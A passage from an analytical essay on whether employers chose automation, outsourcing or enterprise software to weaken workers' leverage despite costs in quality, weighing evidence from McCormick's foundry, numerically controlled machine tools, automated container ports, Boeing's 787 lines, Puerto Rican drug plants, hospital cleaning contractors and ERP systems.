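The union did eventually lose. The company locked its workers out in February 1886, and the conflict continued into May, when police killed two workers outside the factory and somebody threw a bomb at a protest meeting in Haymarket Square. Biggs counts McCormick among the employers who finally destroyed their workers' ability to act together. But he also found that workers lost ground across Chicago that year, mostly at workplaces that had not bought molding machines. Among firms in a state survey whose workers had gained concessions in May, nearly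 half had withdrawn them by November. Employers also had strikebreakers, blacklists and private detectives, and nobody knows how much the machines added to their effect.

Molding machines improved later. *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* (Kennedy, 1911), a socialist article with no sympathy for the owners, described foundries installing the machines in growing numbers because they had become increasingly profitable. By then the molders' union had declared that it did not oppose the machines and had begun to admit their operators. McCormick may therefore have bought a promising technology too early because the strike made him unwilling to wait.

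### A machine that failed to weaken anyone

The self-acting spinning mule is a useful comparison because it worked but did not teach cotton spinners the docility Andrew Ure expected. William Lazonick traced what happened in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979). The mule no longer needed a man's strength and touch to guide it, but somebody still had to keep it running and supervise the piecers, the assistants who mended broken threads. In Lancashire, the mill owners left both jobs to the spinners, whom they now called minders. The minder recruited his piecers, drove them and paid them out of his own earnings, which spared the owner the cost of a foreman.

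Lazonick argued that this arrangement suited employers who were competing hard with one another and couldn't easily afford a long fight to replace it. The minders kept their place above the piecers, and by the late nineteenth century they had one of the strongest unions in Britain, with agreed lists of piece rates. Their leverage had come to depend more on their authority over other workers than on a skill the machine could copy. A machine bought to remove one source of leverage may leave another untouched, so a union's later strength is poor evidence about why employers bought the machine.

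### Two ways to automate a machine tool

McCormick's critics can compare his machines with the molders they replaced. The historian David Noble made a subtler argument about American factories after the Second World War, in a 1978 article and then in his book *Forces of Production* (1984). He thought employers would have automated anyway, but had two ways to do it and chose the one that took more control from workers.

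Machine tools are power-driven machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal into shape. A skilled machinist read the drawing, decided the order of the cuts, set the speed of the tool and the rate at which it moved through the metal, and adjusted both based on what he saw and heard. By 1945 engineers had motors that could position a cutting tool precisely in response to an electrical signal, but they had not settled where the signal would come from.

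Under record-playback, it came from the machinist:

1. The machinist made the first part by hand, on a machine with sensors attached to its moving parts.
2. The sensors turned each movement into an electrical signal, and a recorder stored the signals on magnetic tape.
3. For the next part, the tape played the signals back to motors, which moved the tool along the same path.
4. When the shop needed a different part, a machinist made a new recording.

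Under numerical control, it came from an office:

1. A programmer studied the drawing and chose the tools, the order of the cuts and the speeds.
2. The programmer described the tool's path as a list of coordinates, moved outward to allow for the width of the cutter.
3. Someone punched the numbers into a paper tape.
4. A control unit on the shop floor read the tape and drove the motors, comparing the tool's actual position with the one on the tape and correcting any difference.
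5. An operator loaded the metal, started the tape and watched for trouble.

Curves made the second method laborious. Early controllers moved the tool in short straight lines, so the programmer had to break each curve into segments. Cutting a circle with a ten-inch radius to within a thousandth of an inch of the true curve takes more than 220 segments. A machinist working by eye with a handwheel needed no such arithmetic for a simple part, which is one reason record-playback looked attractive.

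According to Winner's summary of Noble, record-playback and numerical control used similar basic electronic and mechanical parts, but the choice between them had serious consequences for power on the shop floor. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist for every new part. With numerical control, the company could in principle keep the knowledge in the office and hire a lower-paid worker to tend the machine, which would make it the more frontloaded system.

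### Noble's evidence

General Electric engineers built a working record-playback system in the late 1940s, soon after a large strike at the company, but General Electric did little to sell it. Decades later, an engineer who had taken part told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control moved those decisions to management, where he thought they belonged. His recollection is direct testimony that someone close to the decision saw management control as an advantage, but it doesn't show how much that advantage mattered relative to cost or accuracy.

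The US Air Force probably mattered more to numerical control than any single manufacturer. It paid for the technology's development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1949 and then for many of the first machines in its contractors' factories. Noble thought this reflected a military taste for command that matched what management wanted. But many early users didn't choose between the two systems at their own expense, so their purchases are weak evidence of what private employers wanted.

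Noble's account of General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, comes closer to a test. The company installed expensive numerically controlled lathes there in the 1960s. Noble writes that they stood idle too often and produced too much scrap, while the union and management quarreled over the operators' pay. The operators were supposed to do little more than press buttons, but the results depended heavily on whether they chose to step in when a tape was wrong or a tool was wearing out.

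Toward the end of the decade, the company started what it called the Pilot Program, in which the operators of one group of machines worked without a foreman and took over much of the planning of their own work. Noble credited the program with reducing scrap and making better use of the machines. But management ended it in the 1970s rather than extend it to the rest of the plant, and Noble concluded that managers valued their authority more than the gain in output.

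Lynn is better evidence than the fate of record-playback because both ways of working used the same machines in the same plant, and managers could see the results. If Noble's account is accurate, they turned down an arrangement that worked better, and control was a large part of the reason. But workers in a small experiment may try harder than they would if everyone had the same terms, and extending the program's extra pay to a whole plant would have cost far more. Lynn also isn't evidence that anyone bought a worse machine, because management had bought the lathes years before and was rejecting a way of organizing people.

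### The objections to Noble

The historical record contains no fair trial of record-playback against numerical control, and this is the most serious gap in Noble's case. Record-playback never had the years of use and improvement that numerical control received. Supporters can argue that this was the injustice. They may be right, but without that development, record-playback can't be used to prove that numerical control performed worse.

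For some work, numerical control clearly worked better than record-playback. Aircraft manufacturers wanted parts such as wing panels, cut from solid metal with surfaces that curved in several directions. Record-playback could copy only what a machinist had done first, and no machinist could steer a cutter by hand along such a surface accurately enough. A recording also preserved the machinist's hesitations and small errors, while a programmer could correct a number and punch a new tape. The Air Force cared most about these complex parts. Noble's argument is stronger for simpler parts, where a recording might have done equally well for less money, but by the time ordinary manufacturers were buying, the government had already paid to develop numerical control.

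B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor, raised a different objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He wrote that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, which make small batches to order. In the tool-and-die trade, nine in ten companies had fewer than 50 employees and more than half had fewer than ten. These companies bought the machines because numerical control suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Working by hand still paid for smaller batches, and larger ones could justify a special machine. Kuttner had never seen the change to numerical control succeed without an experienced machinist in charge, and he thought machinists gained by it because they now planned the cutting as well as doing it. He accepted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting but considered them an exception.

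James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied with figures from a 1983 industry survey. Plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the country's numerically controlled machines, so Kuttner was wrong to describe the technology as belonging to tiny firms. Fallows added that the machines were at first so expensive that companies used them only with Air Force subsidies, and that the smallest plants' share was now growing.

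The same survey also weakens Noble's argument. Plants with more than 100 employees also had 60% of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than metal-cutting in general was. If the wish to weaken unions had driven most purchases, large plants, where unions tended to be strong, should have had a disproportionate share of the numerically controlled machines. They may well have had one in the 1960s, when the Air Force was paying. Twenty years later the machines had spread to thousands of small shops whose owners knew their machinists personally, and Kuttner's explanation is more plausible for those owners.

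The best statistical evidence covers the computerized descendants of these machines. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) studies American industries from 1970 to 2010. It treats an industry as more exposed to computerization if the types of tool it used at the outset were the ones that later shifted furthest to computer control. Simply comparing firms that bought computerized tools with firms that did not could have been misleading, because the buyers might have been doing better anyway.

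Industries more exposed to computerized tools raised their output per worker and cut production jobs, so the tools as a group did not lower productivity. Workers in the affected areas moved from metal manufacturing to other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school. But union members, who had the most leverage, were shielded from the job losses.

Neither result settles the dispute with Noble. Boustan and her colleagues compared more computerization with less, whereas he compared numerical control with a rival technology that had vanished by 1970. Output per worker also doesn't measure reliability, although an industry could hardly have raised it for forty years while scrapping much of what it made. Union members were shielded, but that doesn't show what employers intended. Employers may have hoped to weaken the unions and found, like the Lancashire mill owners, that the unions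 could protect their members. Still, anyone who calls numerical control a worse technology now has to explain why productivity rose where it spread.

Noble therefore has good evidence that managers welcomed the control and some evidence that managers at Lynn gave up output to keep it, but no comparison showing that they bought the worse machine.

### Container ports

Ports provide recent data from many sites, which the older cases lack. At an automated container terminal, driverless vehicles carry containers between the ship and the storage yard, or computer-controlled cranes stack them there, or both. Ports are also a natural place to look for a control motive because dockworkers have unusually strong unions and a stoppage at a major port has effects far inland.

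In 2017 the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed more than 40 people in or around the port industry, including academics and staff of port operators, equipment suppliers and shipping companies. Over three-quarters of the respondents were senior managers. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* reported a wide gap between what they expected of automation and what they thought it had achieved.

| Change compared with a conventional port | Expected | Reported |
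|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | down 25–55% | down 15–35% |
| Productivity | up 10–35% | down 7–15% |

One executive at a global port operator said that quay cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, averaged a little over 20 moves an hour at fully automated terminals. Many conventional terminals managed more than 35. A ship with 3,000 containers to move and four cranes would spend about 34 hours at the dock if the cranes each made 22 moves an hour, and about 20 hours if they made 37.

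The respondents also said that the machines handled unusual situations badly. At many ports, exceptions were the greatest obstacle to higher productivity, and more than 60% of the operators agreed that the likely cause was automating clumsy manual procedures without simplifying them first. But automated ports were safer and more predictable, and they had fewer "human-related disruptions". The pharmacy's packing machine had much the same strengths and weaknesses, except that the port machines were also slower.

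The figures are the impressions of about 40 people, some of whom sold the equipment, and McKinsey did not measure the same terminal before and after automation. Later studies have mostly supported the finding that automation does not reliably increase speed. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in its review *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Whether they handled containers more cheaply depended on the place, since automation saves more where wages are high.

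*The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) compared 20 ports around the Mediterranean. Each port received an efficiency score between 0 and 1, based on how many containers it handled with its quays, land and cranes, relative to the best performers in the group. Ports with more containers per ship call tended to score higher. Ports with more advanced automation tended to score slightly lower, by 0.04 or 0.08 for each standard deviation increase in automation, depending on which other factors the analysis included.

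That is a small difference in a small sample, and Tsagkaris and Moschovou warn against reading it as cause and effect. Their automation index rests on their own judgment of each port's technology. Some ports may also have been partway through an expensive conversion and not yet fully using their new equipment.

Terminal operators report better results. Geraldine Knatz, Theo Notteboom and Thanos Pallis identified 62 automated terminals worldwide in 2021 and received survey answers from 32 of them. According to the summary on PortEconomics, the research website to which all three belong, the operators got most of the benefits they had expected. For instance, trucks spent less time waiting, and emissions fell by more than the operators had hoped. Labor savings were close to expectations, slightly below them in the United States and Europe and slightly above in Pacific Asia. But the operators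 were judging their own investments, and terminals with embarrassing results may have been among the 30 that didn't answer.

### The evidence from Los Angeles and Long Beach

The employers' strongest evidence comes from two automated terminals in southern California, TraPac in Los Angeles and Long Beach Container Terminal. In *Terminal Automation in Southern California*, Nacht and Henry (2022) used figures from the ports and from the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents West Coast port employers. Between January 2020 and February 2022, the automated terminals handled an average of 510 standard twenty-foot units per acre, compared with about 350 at conventional terminals nearby. They also handled up to twice as many per hour of dockworkers' labor. Paid hours rose by 31.5% at the two terminals from 2015 to 2021, compared with 13.9% at the others, so Nacht and Henry argue that automation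 created work.

These results and McKinsey's can both be true, because automated cranes stack containers higher and closer together, which fits more on each acre even if each ship takes longer to unload. A terminal surrounded by a city may accept slower cranes to save space, and the two California ports have almost no room to expand. As with the pharmacy, whether the machines are worse depends on whose measure is used, since the shipping line wants fast unloading and the landlord wants more containers per acre.

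The claim about jobs is weaker. Container traffic at the two automated terminals more than doubled while paid hours rose by less than a third, so labor per container fell by more than a third. Paid hours rose because there was more traffic to handle. Long Beach Container Terminal was also opening in stages during those years, and a bigger terminal would have attracted more ships whatever equipment it used.

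### Did dockworkers' leverage count?

Port operators who bought automated equipment after McKinsey published its survey results in 2018 could have known that it might slow their cranes. Many of the respondents already knew. They reported lower productivity in the survey, yet 80% expected at least half of all new port projects in the next five years to be partly or fully automated. The returns weren't obviously attractive either. At some automated ports, they fell short of the industry norm of about 8% by up to one percentage point, which would be $14 million a year on the $1.4 billion that the Long Beach terminal cost.

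These surveys don't show that any operator gave up that much for protection against strikes, though one might willingly have done so. McKinsey's example of a human-related disruption is a shift change, and the "elimination of human factors" that the terminal operators welcomed could refer as easily to tiredness or uneven driving as to strikes. No one has published the equivalent of McCormick's letter for a modern port. Operators also had ordinary reasons to buy, including lower running costs, scarce land and the belief that they would manage the technology better than the last buyer had.

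High pay is one of those reasons. Nacht and Henry put the average earnings of a full-time West Coast dockworker at about $195,000, nearly three times the income of the median American household. Much of that pay is probably worker rent, so Acemoglu and Restrepo's model would predict early automation on the docks even if operators never considered strikes.

Automation also protects a port from strikes less than it might seem to. At the time of the International Transport Forum's review, no container terminal had fully automated its quay cranes, although some had moved the operators to remote controls. A union that represents the remaining crane operators and mechanics can still stop ships from being loaded and unloaded, and a strike now leaves the employer with far more money tied up in idle equipment. This is an unusually clear case of the hold-up problem, and it helps explain why American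 unions have been able to bargain over the machines themselves.

The West Coast dockworkers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, accepted labor-saving machinery in 1960, digital technology in 2002 after a dispute that closed the ports for 11 days, and fully mechanized and robotic terminals in 2008. Each time it won better pay and benefits in return, including a guarantee of up to 40 hours' income a week for eligible members who can't find full-time work. Employers kept the right to automate in the contract that runs until July 2028, but they give workers some of the gains from the machines in advance.

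On the East and Gulf Coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association has refused to sell employers the right to automate fully. It struck for three days in October 2024, and in February 2025 its members ratified a contract that lasts until September 2030. Employers may not build fully automated terminals or use equipment that runs without human involvement. They can introduce partly automated cranes and other new technology only if they guarantee staffing. Under those terms, an operator can still gain space or speed from a new machine, but can't gain much by employing fewer dockworkers. If East Coast terminals keep buying partly automated cranes, that would suggest that the machines are worth having for reasons other than reducing staff.

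## Did companies move work elsewhere at a cost in quality to escape strong workforces?

Moving work to another site or company isn't automation, because people still do the work. But it can weaken a workforce in much the same way as a machine that needs few attendants. A second site can keep producing when the first one stops, like the separate production lines in Stole and Zwiebel's example. In 2011, the Daily Herald's *Boeing site picked for upper hand with unions* described plans to assemble ten of Boeing's 787 airliners a month, three of them in South Carolina and the rest near Seattle. A strike near Seattle would then stop 70% of production instead of all of it. An employer can also gain just by threatening to move work, because the threat costs little and workers who believe it may accept lower pay.

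The Boeing 787, an unusually well-documented case, involved two separate decisions that critics often treat as one. In the early 2000s, Boeing chose outside companies to design and build most of the plane's major sections. In 2009, it chose to put a second assembly line of its own in South Carolina, where its workers had no union.

### Outside suppliers for the 787

In *Out-Sourced Profits*, a paper presented at a Boeing symposium, Hart-Smith (2001), a senior engineer at the company, warned that outsourcing creates work as well as removing it. A company that buys a section of an aircraft has to write a fuller specification than its own workshop would need, ship the section, send inspectors to the supplier and change the contract whenever a drawing is wrong. If the suppliers have used up all the permitted error in their measurements, the sections won't fit together and have to be reworked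 during final assembly. Accountants charged these costs as overhead to the work that stayed in-house, which made that work look expensive and encouraged managers to outsource more.

Hart-Smith blamed outsourcing on a financial measure, return on net assets. A company that earns $10 million on $100 million of assets has a return of 10%. If it sells half its factories and then earns $7 million on $50 million, its return rises to 14% even though it earns less.

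Employees emailed the paper around the company and pinned it to factory noticeboards, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003), so the executives planning the 787 could have known its argument. They had other reasons to outsource. They wanted partners to share the development cost, and 70% of Boeing's products went to foreign buyers, some of whom asked for a share of the manufacturing as a condition of sale. Hart-Smith accepted that such deals might be worthwhile but thought Boeing should count them as a cost of selling aircraft, not a saving.

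Boeing planned to deliver the first 787 in May 2008 but did not do so until September 2011. *A wing and a prayer* (Peterson, 2011) lists seven delays, at least three of which involved suppliers. To regain control of the work, Boeing paid $580 million for the South Carolina operations of one supplier, Vought. When regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 because of its batteries, Boeing engineers blamed the supply chain for other poor electrical components too, according to IRE's *Boeing 787's problems blamed on outsourcing, lack of oversight*.

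The suppliers were only partly to blame. Most of the 787's body and wings were carbon composite, which was new for a large airliner, and Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, admitted that the company had tried too many firsts at once. The amount of outsourcing can't explain the trouble by itself. Boeing told Peterson that it bought 65% of the 787's airframe from outsiders, about the same share as for the earlier 777. But it had never before let outsiders design and make the wings.

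Outsourcing was a poor way for Boeing to escape its machinists, if that was the aim. Every 787 still had to pass through Everett, its factory site north of Seattle, and when the machinists struck for 58 days in 2008, production stopped. A supplier that was the only source of a section could now stop the line too, and Hart-Smith had warned that Boeing would have to rescue any such supplier in difficulty. Outsourcing probably shrank the workforce that could strike. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's factories around Seattle had 27,000 machinists in 1989 and 15,000 in 2003, for a similar number of planes, though better design and production methods explain some of the fall. Managers may have welcomed a smaller workforce, but cost-sharing and foreign sales are enough to explain the decision to outsource.

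### A second assembly line without a union

The evidence of a labor motive is much stronger for South Carolina. By April 2009, five months after the machinists' strike, Boeing's board was reviewing Project Gemini, a plan to set up assembly outside the Seattle area. The board papers later became evidence in a legal case, and the machinists' union released some of them in September 2011.

According to the Daily Herald, Boeing executives rated a South Carolina factory as the option most likely to fail, with the worst consequences if it did. They expected it to cost $1.5 billion and to reduce earnings on a third of the 787s on order. The startup costs were significantly greater than for expanding in Everett. The Stand's *Boeing documents*, a copy of the union's press release, adds that executives expected the new workers to be less productive and warned of "skill dilution".

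In return, Boeing expected to gain bargaining power. FlightGlobal, a trade publication, reported that one of the three objectives put to the board was "rebalancing an unbalanced and uncompetitive labour relationship". The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper strongly critical of the move, found another Boeing document that listed an aim to "create long-term change in union leverage". The union chose which pages to publish, and Boeing's lawyers blacked out many of the figures, but Boeing did not disown the documents. The company said in a statement that the choice was a legitimate business decision based on several factors, according to International Business Times' *Union says documents bolster NLRB case vs Boeing*.

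Luttig (2011), Boeing's general counsel, described those factors to a US Senate committee in *Statement of The Honorable J. Michael Luttig*. He testified that South Carolina had offered several hundred million dollars in incentives, that Boeing already made 787 fuselage sections there, and that the company wanted its assembly lines in more than one region. He also said the 2008 strike had cost $1.8 billion in revenue that year and reduced deliveries by 105 aircraft.

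Luttig came close to admitting that leverage decided where Boeing put the line, though he meant to show that the company had nothing against the union. He told the senators that Boeing had leaned toward Everett, which had skilled workers and lower construction costs. In 2009 it offered to put the line there if the machinists agreed not to strike until 2022 and accepted slower pay growth. The union would extend its contract only to 2020, and it wanted future aircraft work for the Seattle area and a promise that Boeing would stay neutral when the union tried to organize workers elsewhere. Boeing refused and chose South Carolina. It would probably have put the line in Everett if the machinists had given up the right to strike on its terms.

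The incentives complicate this. The Stand cites an original estimate of $450 million and a local newspaper's later count of at least $900 million. Either amount would have covered a good part of the extra cost, but so many figures are blacked out that outsiders can't tell whether the executives' gloomy forecasts already included the money. But Everett also had its own tax package from 2003, worth about $3 billion.

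The line gave Boeing only modest direct protection against strikes, since at three planes a month it would have built about six during another 58-day strike. The gain in pay negotiations could have been larger. Boeing had about 25,000 machinists around Seattle, so to recover the full $1.5 billion in ten years, it would have had to keep each machinist's pay $6,000 a year below what they would otherwise have won. The pay difference it actually needed was smaller, because expanding Everett would also have cost money and South Carolina was covering part of the cost of the new line.

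In April 2011, the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organize and strike, issued a complaint against Boeing. The board's lawyers alleged that the company had chosen a non-union site to retaliate for past strikes and discourage future ones. NLRB's *Boeing complaint background* quotes an interview in which Jim Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, called strikes "the overriding factor" and said Boeing couldn't afford one every three years. Luttig objected that the agency had left out Albaugh's next remark, which gave the rapid growth of wages as a second overriding factor. His objection to the quotation is fair, but the workers' leverage still influenced the decision, because the machinists had won many of those wages by being able to strike.

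Luttig also argued that the law lets employers place work where it will reduce the impact of future strikes, as long as they aren't punishing workers for past ones. No judge ever decided whether Boeing was punishing its workers. An administrative law judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2011, according to a union presentation, *Boeing's High Stakes Strategy to Flee Collective Bargaining with the IAM*. But in December the machinists approved a new contract that kept work on the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's smaller airliner, in Renton, near Seattle. The union then asked the board to drop the complaint, and it did, as Dunlop (2011) reported in *NLRB drops complaint against Boeing*. The legal question matters less here because leverage can influence a decision whether or not the employer is retaliating.

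### Quality in South Carolina and Washington

In April 2019 Natalie Kitroeff and David Gelles reported in The New York Times that workers at the South Carolina factory had described metal shavings left near wiring and pressure to put speed before quality. Qatar Airways had stopped accepting aircraft from the factory. Boeing defended its work there. From late 2020 until August 2022, the company delivered few 787s while it dealt with tiny gaps where fuselage sections joined and with other faults. These faults affected aircraft from both assembly lines. Some began in Boeing's South Carolina fuselage plant, but others came from suppliers as far away as Italy.

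Boeing's unionized factories have had serious failures too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and federal investigators found that workers in Renton had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without four bolts. In 2019 the US Air Force temporarily stopped accepting tankers from Everett because it found loose tools and debris inside them. A fair test would compare defects per aircraft on the two 787 lines in the same years, but Boeing has not published that comparison. The executives' forecasts are therefore stronger evidence than the later scandals for the claim that Boeing knowingly chose the worse option. Those forecasts were mainly about cost, delay and productivity.

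Boeing closed its 787 line in Everett, Washington, in 2021, after the pandemic had cut demand, and now assembles the plane only in South Carolina. When its Washington machinists struck for more than seven weeks in 2024, 787 assembly continued because the move had taken away their leverage over that plane. They still had leverage over the planes built in Washington. The strike stopped the 737 line, and the machinists won raises of 38% over four years.

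### Threats that moved nothing

The South Carolina line also made Boeing's later threats believable. In 2013, Boeing was deciding where to build its new 777X. According to Jon Holden, president of the machinists' district around Seattle, the company offered to keep the work in Everett if the machinists extended their contract to 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In exchange, the machinists gave up their traditional pension plan, accepted higher medical costs and, he said, had stagnating wages for more than ten years. The work stayed with the same skilled workforce, so such a threat can lower pay without any loss of quality.

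*Uneasy terrain* (Bronfenbrenner 2000), a study for the US Trade Deficit Review Commission, covers a random sample of about 400 campaigns from 1998 and 1999 in which workers voted on whether to have a union. Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University, surveyed the unions' lead organizers. Just over half of the employers had threatened to close all or part of the workplace. The share was 68% in industries that could move fairly easily, such as manufacturing, and 36% in those that mostly couldn't, such as health care and retail. Unions won 38% of the votes where employers made threats and 51% where they didn't. Only about 3% of the employers who threatened to close carried out the threat.

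The difference in win rates may overstate the effect of the threats, because employers who threaten to close probably also fight unions in other ways. Organizers may also remember threats better after losing. The difference between industries is more persuasive, since it suggests that employers made the threat mainly where workers would believe it.

Moving work may have harmed unions less than threatening to move it. Magnani and Prentice, in *Outsourcing and Unionization*, studied US manufacturing from 1973 to 1994 and found no evidence that outsourcing reduced union membership. It also didn't reduce the extra pay that union members earned in the jobs most open to replacement, and union members whose jobs outsourcing could not replace gained from it. These findings are compatible with Bronfenbrenner's because she looked at workers who were trying to form a union, while most of the members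 in Magnani and Prentice's study already had one.

### Drug plants in Puerto Rico

A 2011 study of drug factories by three business-school researchers, Gray, Roth and Leiblein, comes closer to measuring how distance affects quality than the evidence from Boeing or the union campaigns. As Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants* explains, they matched 30 plants in Puerto Rico with similar plants on the US mainland that belonged to the same companies. Puerto Rico is a US territory, so this is offshoring only in a loose sense, but the Food and Drug Administration inspects plants in both places, which makes the results comparable. Because each pair had one owner, the comparison separates the effect of location from the effect of hiring an outside supplier.

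The Puerto Rican plants had a higher quality risk, meaning that, judging by their inspection records, they had more trouble following good manufacturing rules. Distance from headquarters, local education levels and the number of similar plants nearby didn't explain the gap, according to Medical Xpress (2011). The researchers concluded that headquarters had difficulty passing on its knowledge because of cultural and, above all, language differences. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. The study measured compliance, not harm to patients, and Pharma Manufacturing's *From the Editor* noted that mainland plants were having the same kinds of problems distressingly often.

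The researchers didn't ask whether the companies wanted to escape strong workforces, and tax savings are a simpler possible explanation. From 1976 until 2006, a federal tax credit let American companies earn profits in Puerto Rico almost free of federal tax, and drug companies were among its largest users. A company might accept some extra quality risk for those savings even if all its mainland workers were docile.

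### Cleaning contractors in hospitals

Hospital cleaning separates the other two factors, because an outside company takes over the work but does it in the same building. Cleaning is also one of the few outsourced jobs whose failures show up in medical records.

*Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti et al., 2017) compared 126 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, between 2010 and 2014. Of these, 51 used contractors for cleaning and 75 used their own staff (Medical Xpress, 2016). The trusts with contractors spent less on cleaning and employed fewer cleaners per bed, but had more infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. However, trusts that outsource may differ in other ways, such as older buildings or tighter budgets.

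*Cheap and Dirty* (Elkomy, Cookson and Jones, 2019) partly addressed this problem by following English hospital trusts over time and controlling for lasting differences between them, such as old buildings, which can't explain why a trust's results change. It too found that contractors cost less but cleaned less well, and that trusts using them had higher rates of MRSA. But if a trust hired contractors because its finances were getting worse, other cuts at the same time could also have spread infections.

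*Superbugs versus Outsourced Cleaners* (Litwin, Avgar and Becker, 2017) found a similar pattern in California for *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhea and can survive for months on surfaces. According to Jacobs's *When Outsourcing Turns Deadly*, hospitals that outsourced half of their cleaning staff had about twice as many cases as hospitals that outsourced none. Litwin and colleagues thought contractors' cleaners were likely to have lower pay, less training and weaker ties to the rest of the hospital. The evidence from two countries and two infections makes it fairly likely that quality really fell. A column in Infection Control Today disputes who is responsible, arguing that many contractors can clean well and that hospitals buy too little cleaning because they don't count the cost of the infections it prevents.

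None of the three studies shows that hospitals wanted to weaken their cleaners' position. In the early 1980s, the British government told hospitals to put cleaning, catering and laundry out to tender. The Conservative Party's 1983 manifesto promised "the maximum possible savings" and firmer control of staff numbers. The savings were a sufficient reason for the policy. Hospital support workers had struck in the winter of 1978–79 and again in 1982, so ministers may well have had the unions in mind too, but the timing is weak evidence of that.

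Some of those savings may have come from workers having less leverage. *A Theory of Outsourcing and Wage Decline* (Holmes and Snider, 2009) models an economy in which workers can push up wages, and finds that companies will split off labor-intensive work unless doing so is too difficult. Suppose cleaners' pay is 3% of a hospital's costs but 80% of a contractor's. A 10% raise would add 0.3% to the hospital's costs, which it could absorb, but 8% to the contractor's, which might lose it the contract. Cleaners who work for the contractor therefore have more reason to fear losing their jobs if they win a raise. A hospital manager who accepted the lowest bid would benefit from this even without thinking about unions.

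### Where moving work did no harm

Hart-Smith supported some outsourcing. He wrote that a specialist workshop with several customers can keep an expensive automated machine busy when a single aircraft company can't, and that the machine's precision saves money at final assembly because the parts fit. He also gave an example from within Boeing, which used to make the body of the 737 in Wichita, Kansas, as three separate barrels and join them in Seattle, where they never quite lined up. Boeing later moved the joining from its assembly workers in Seattle to Wichita, which then shipped the body complete. Engineers redesigned the joints to suit, with adjustable panels that covered the gaps, and the alignment problem went away.

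Airbus, Boeing's European rival, is the largest example. It has always made its aircraft in sections in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, and by the time Peterson wrote, it had overtaken Boeing as the world's largest aircraft manufacturer despite the borders and languages between its factories. Airbus spread its work out mainly because each of the governments behind it wanted a share. Those countries had strong unions, so the company was hardly escaping organized labor.

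## Did company-wide software take control from workers, and what did it cost?

Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs a company's orders, stock, accounts and pay in one system, using standard procedures. Many large companies bought it during the 1990s, often in the form of R/3, from the German firm SAP. Until then, a typical manufacturer had separate programs for its warehouse, accounts and payroll, and clerks sorted out the differences between them. ERP changes how much clerks, storekeepers and supervisors can decide for themselves.

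### One purchase order

Suppose a pump fails in a hypothetical food factory. Without ERP, the maintenance supervisor phones a supplier he trusts, has a new seal by the afternoon, and gives the invoice to the accounts office with a note. With ERP, the same purchase goes through fixed steps:

1. The supervisor fills in a request on a screen. The software rejects it unless he enters an item number, a quantity, a delivery date and the budget that will pay.
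2. The software sends the request to someone with permission to approve that amount.
3. A buyer turns the approved request into an order, using a list of approved suppliers.
4. A storekeeper records what arrives.
5. The software compares the supplier's invoice with the order and the delivery record, and blocks payment if the three don't agree within a set margin.
6. At every step, it stores the user's name, the time and any change.

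The supervisor used to choose the supplier and the timing. Now the people who set up the software have made most of those choices in advance, and the approver and the buyer make the rest. The company can negotiate one price for seals at all its factories, and a supervisor can't easily order from a relative and approve the bill himself. The company may also gain some leverage over the supervisor, because if he quits, a replacement can follow the steps on the screen. The software also records who did what, which makes staff easier to monitor.

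### When the case is unusual

The steps work well for a part the factory buys every month. But the pump may be so old that its seal has no item number, or it may fail on a Saturday when the only approver is away. The supplier may send nine seals instead of ten, so the invoice doesn't match the delivery. These problems aren't rare in a factory, and any of them would hold up the order or the payment.

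The supervisor can then wait or work around the software. He might order the seal under another part's number, split a large purchase into two that fall below the approval limit, or buy the seal first and do the paperwork on Monday. The pump runs again, but the stock record may now list a part that isn't on the shelf. Workarounds give staff back some discretion, but they can corrupt the information that was one of the main reasons for buying the software.

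*Enacting Integrated Information Technology* (Boudreau and Robey, 2005) studied an ERP system in a large government agency that had expected it to transform the organization. Staff at first avoided the software as much as they could, and later worked around its limits in ways nobody had intended, even though such systems are generally assumed to leave users little freedom. In a seminar paper on the same research, Robey (2003) described the later stage as a less perfunctory use of the system. The workarounds were therefore more than resistance, since people who had barely used the software were now doing more of their work with it, partly in ways they chose themselves.

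Similar studies usually rely on a few interviews. *Workarounds in enterprise systems*, a review of this research, still argues that workarounds are probably endemic, because even small, more or less random sets of interviews turn up a variety of them. That is plausible, though researchers who look for workarounds are also more likely to publish when they find some.

Imported software can fail to fit a workplace in something as basic as how it records names. *Cultural Fits and Misfits* (2000), by Christina Soh and her colleagues, describes public hospitals in Singapore whose software was designed for Western first and last names. Chinese, Malay and Indian patients' names followed other patterns, so registration staff had to decide which part of a name to enter in each field.

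### Who gained control?

In *Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems as a Technology of Power* (2002), Siew Kien Sia and colleagues studied whether a hospital's ERP system empowered staff or subjected them to more monitoring. It could have done either, since it gave employees more information about the hospital's work and managers more information about the employees. The study found that the system mostly reinforced the power managers already had. One hospital can't represent every workplace, but the finding fits the purchase order example, where the supervisor has less say over the process despite seeing more of it.

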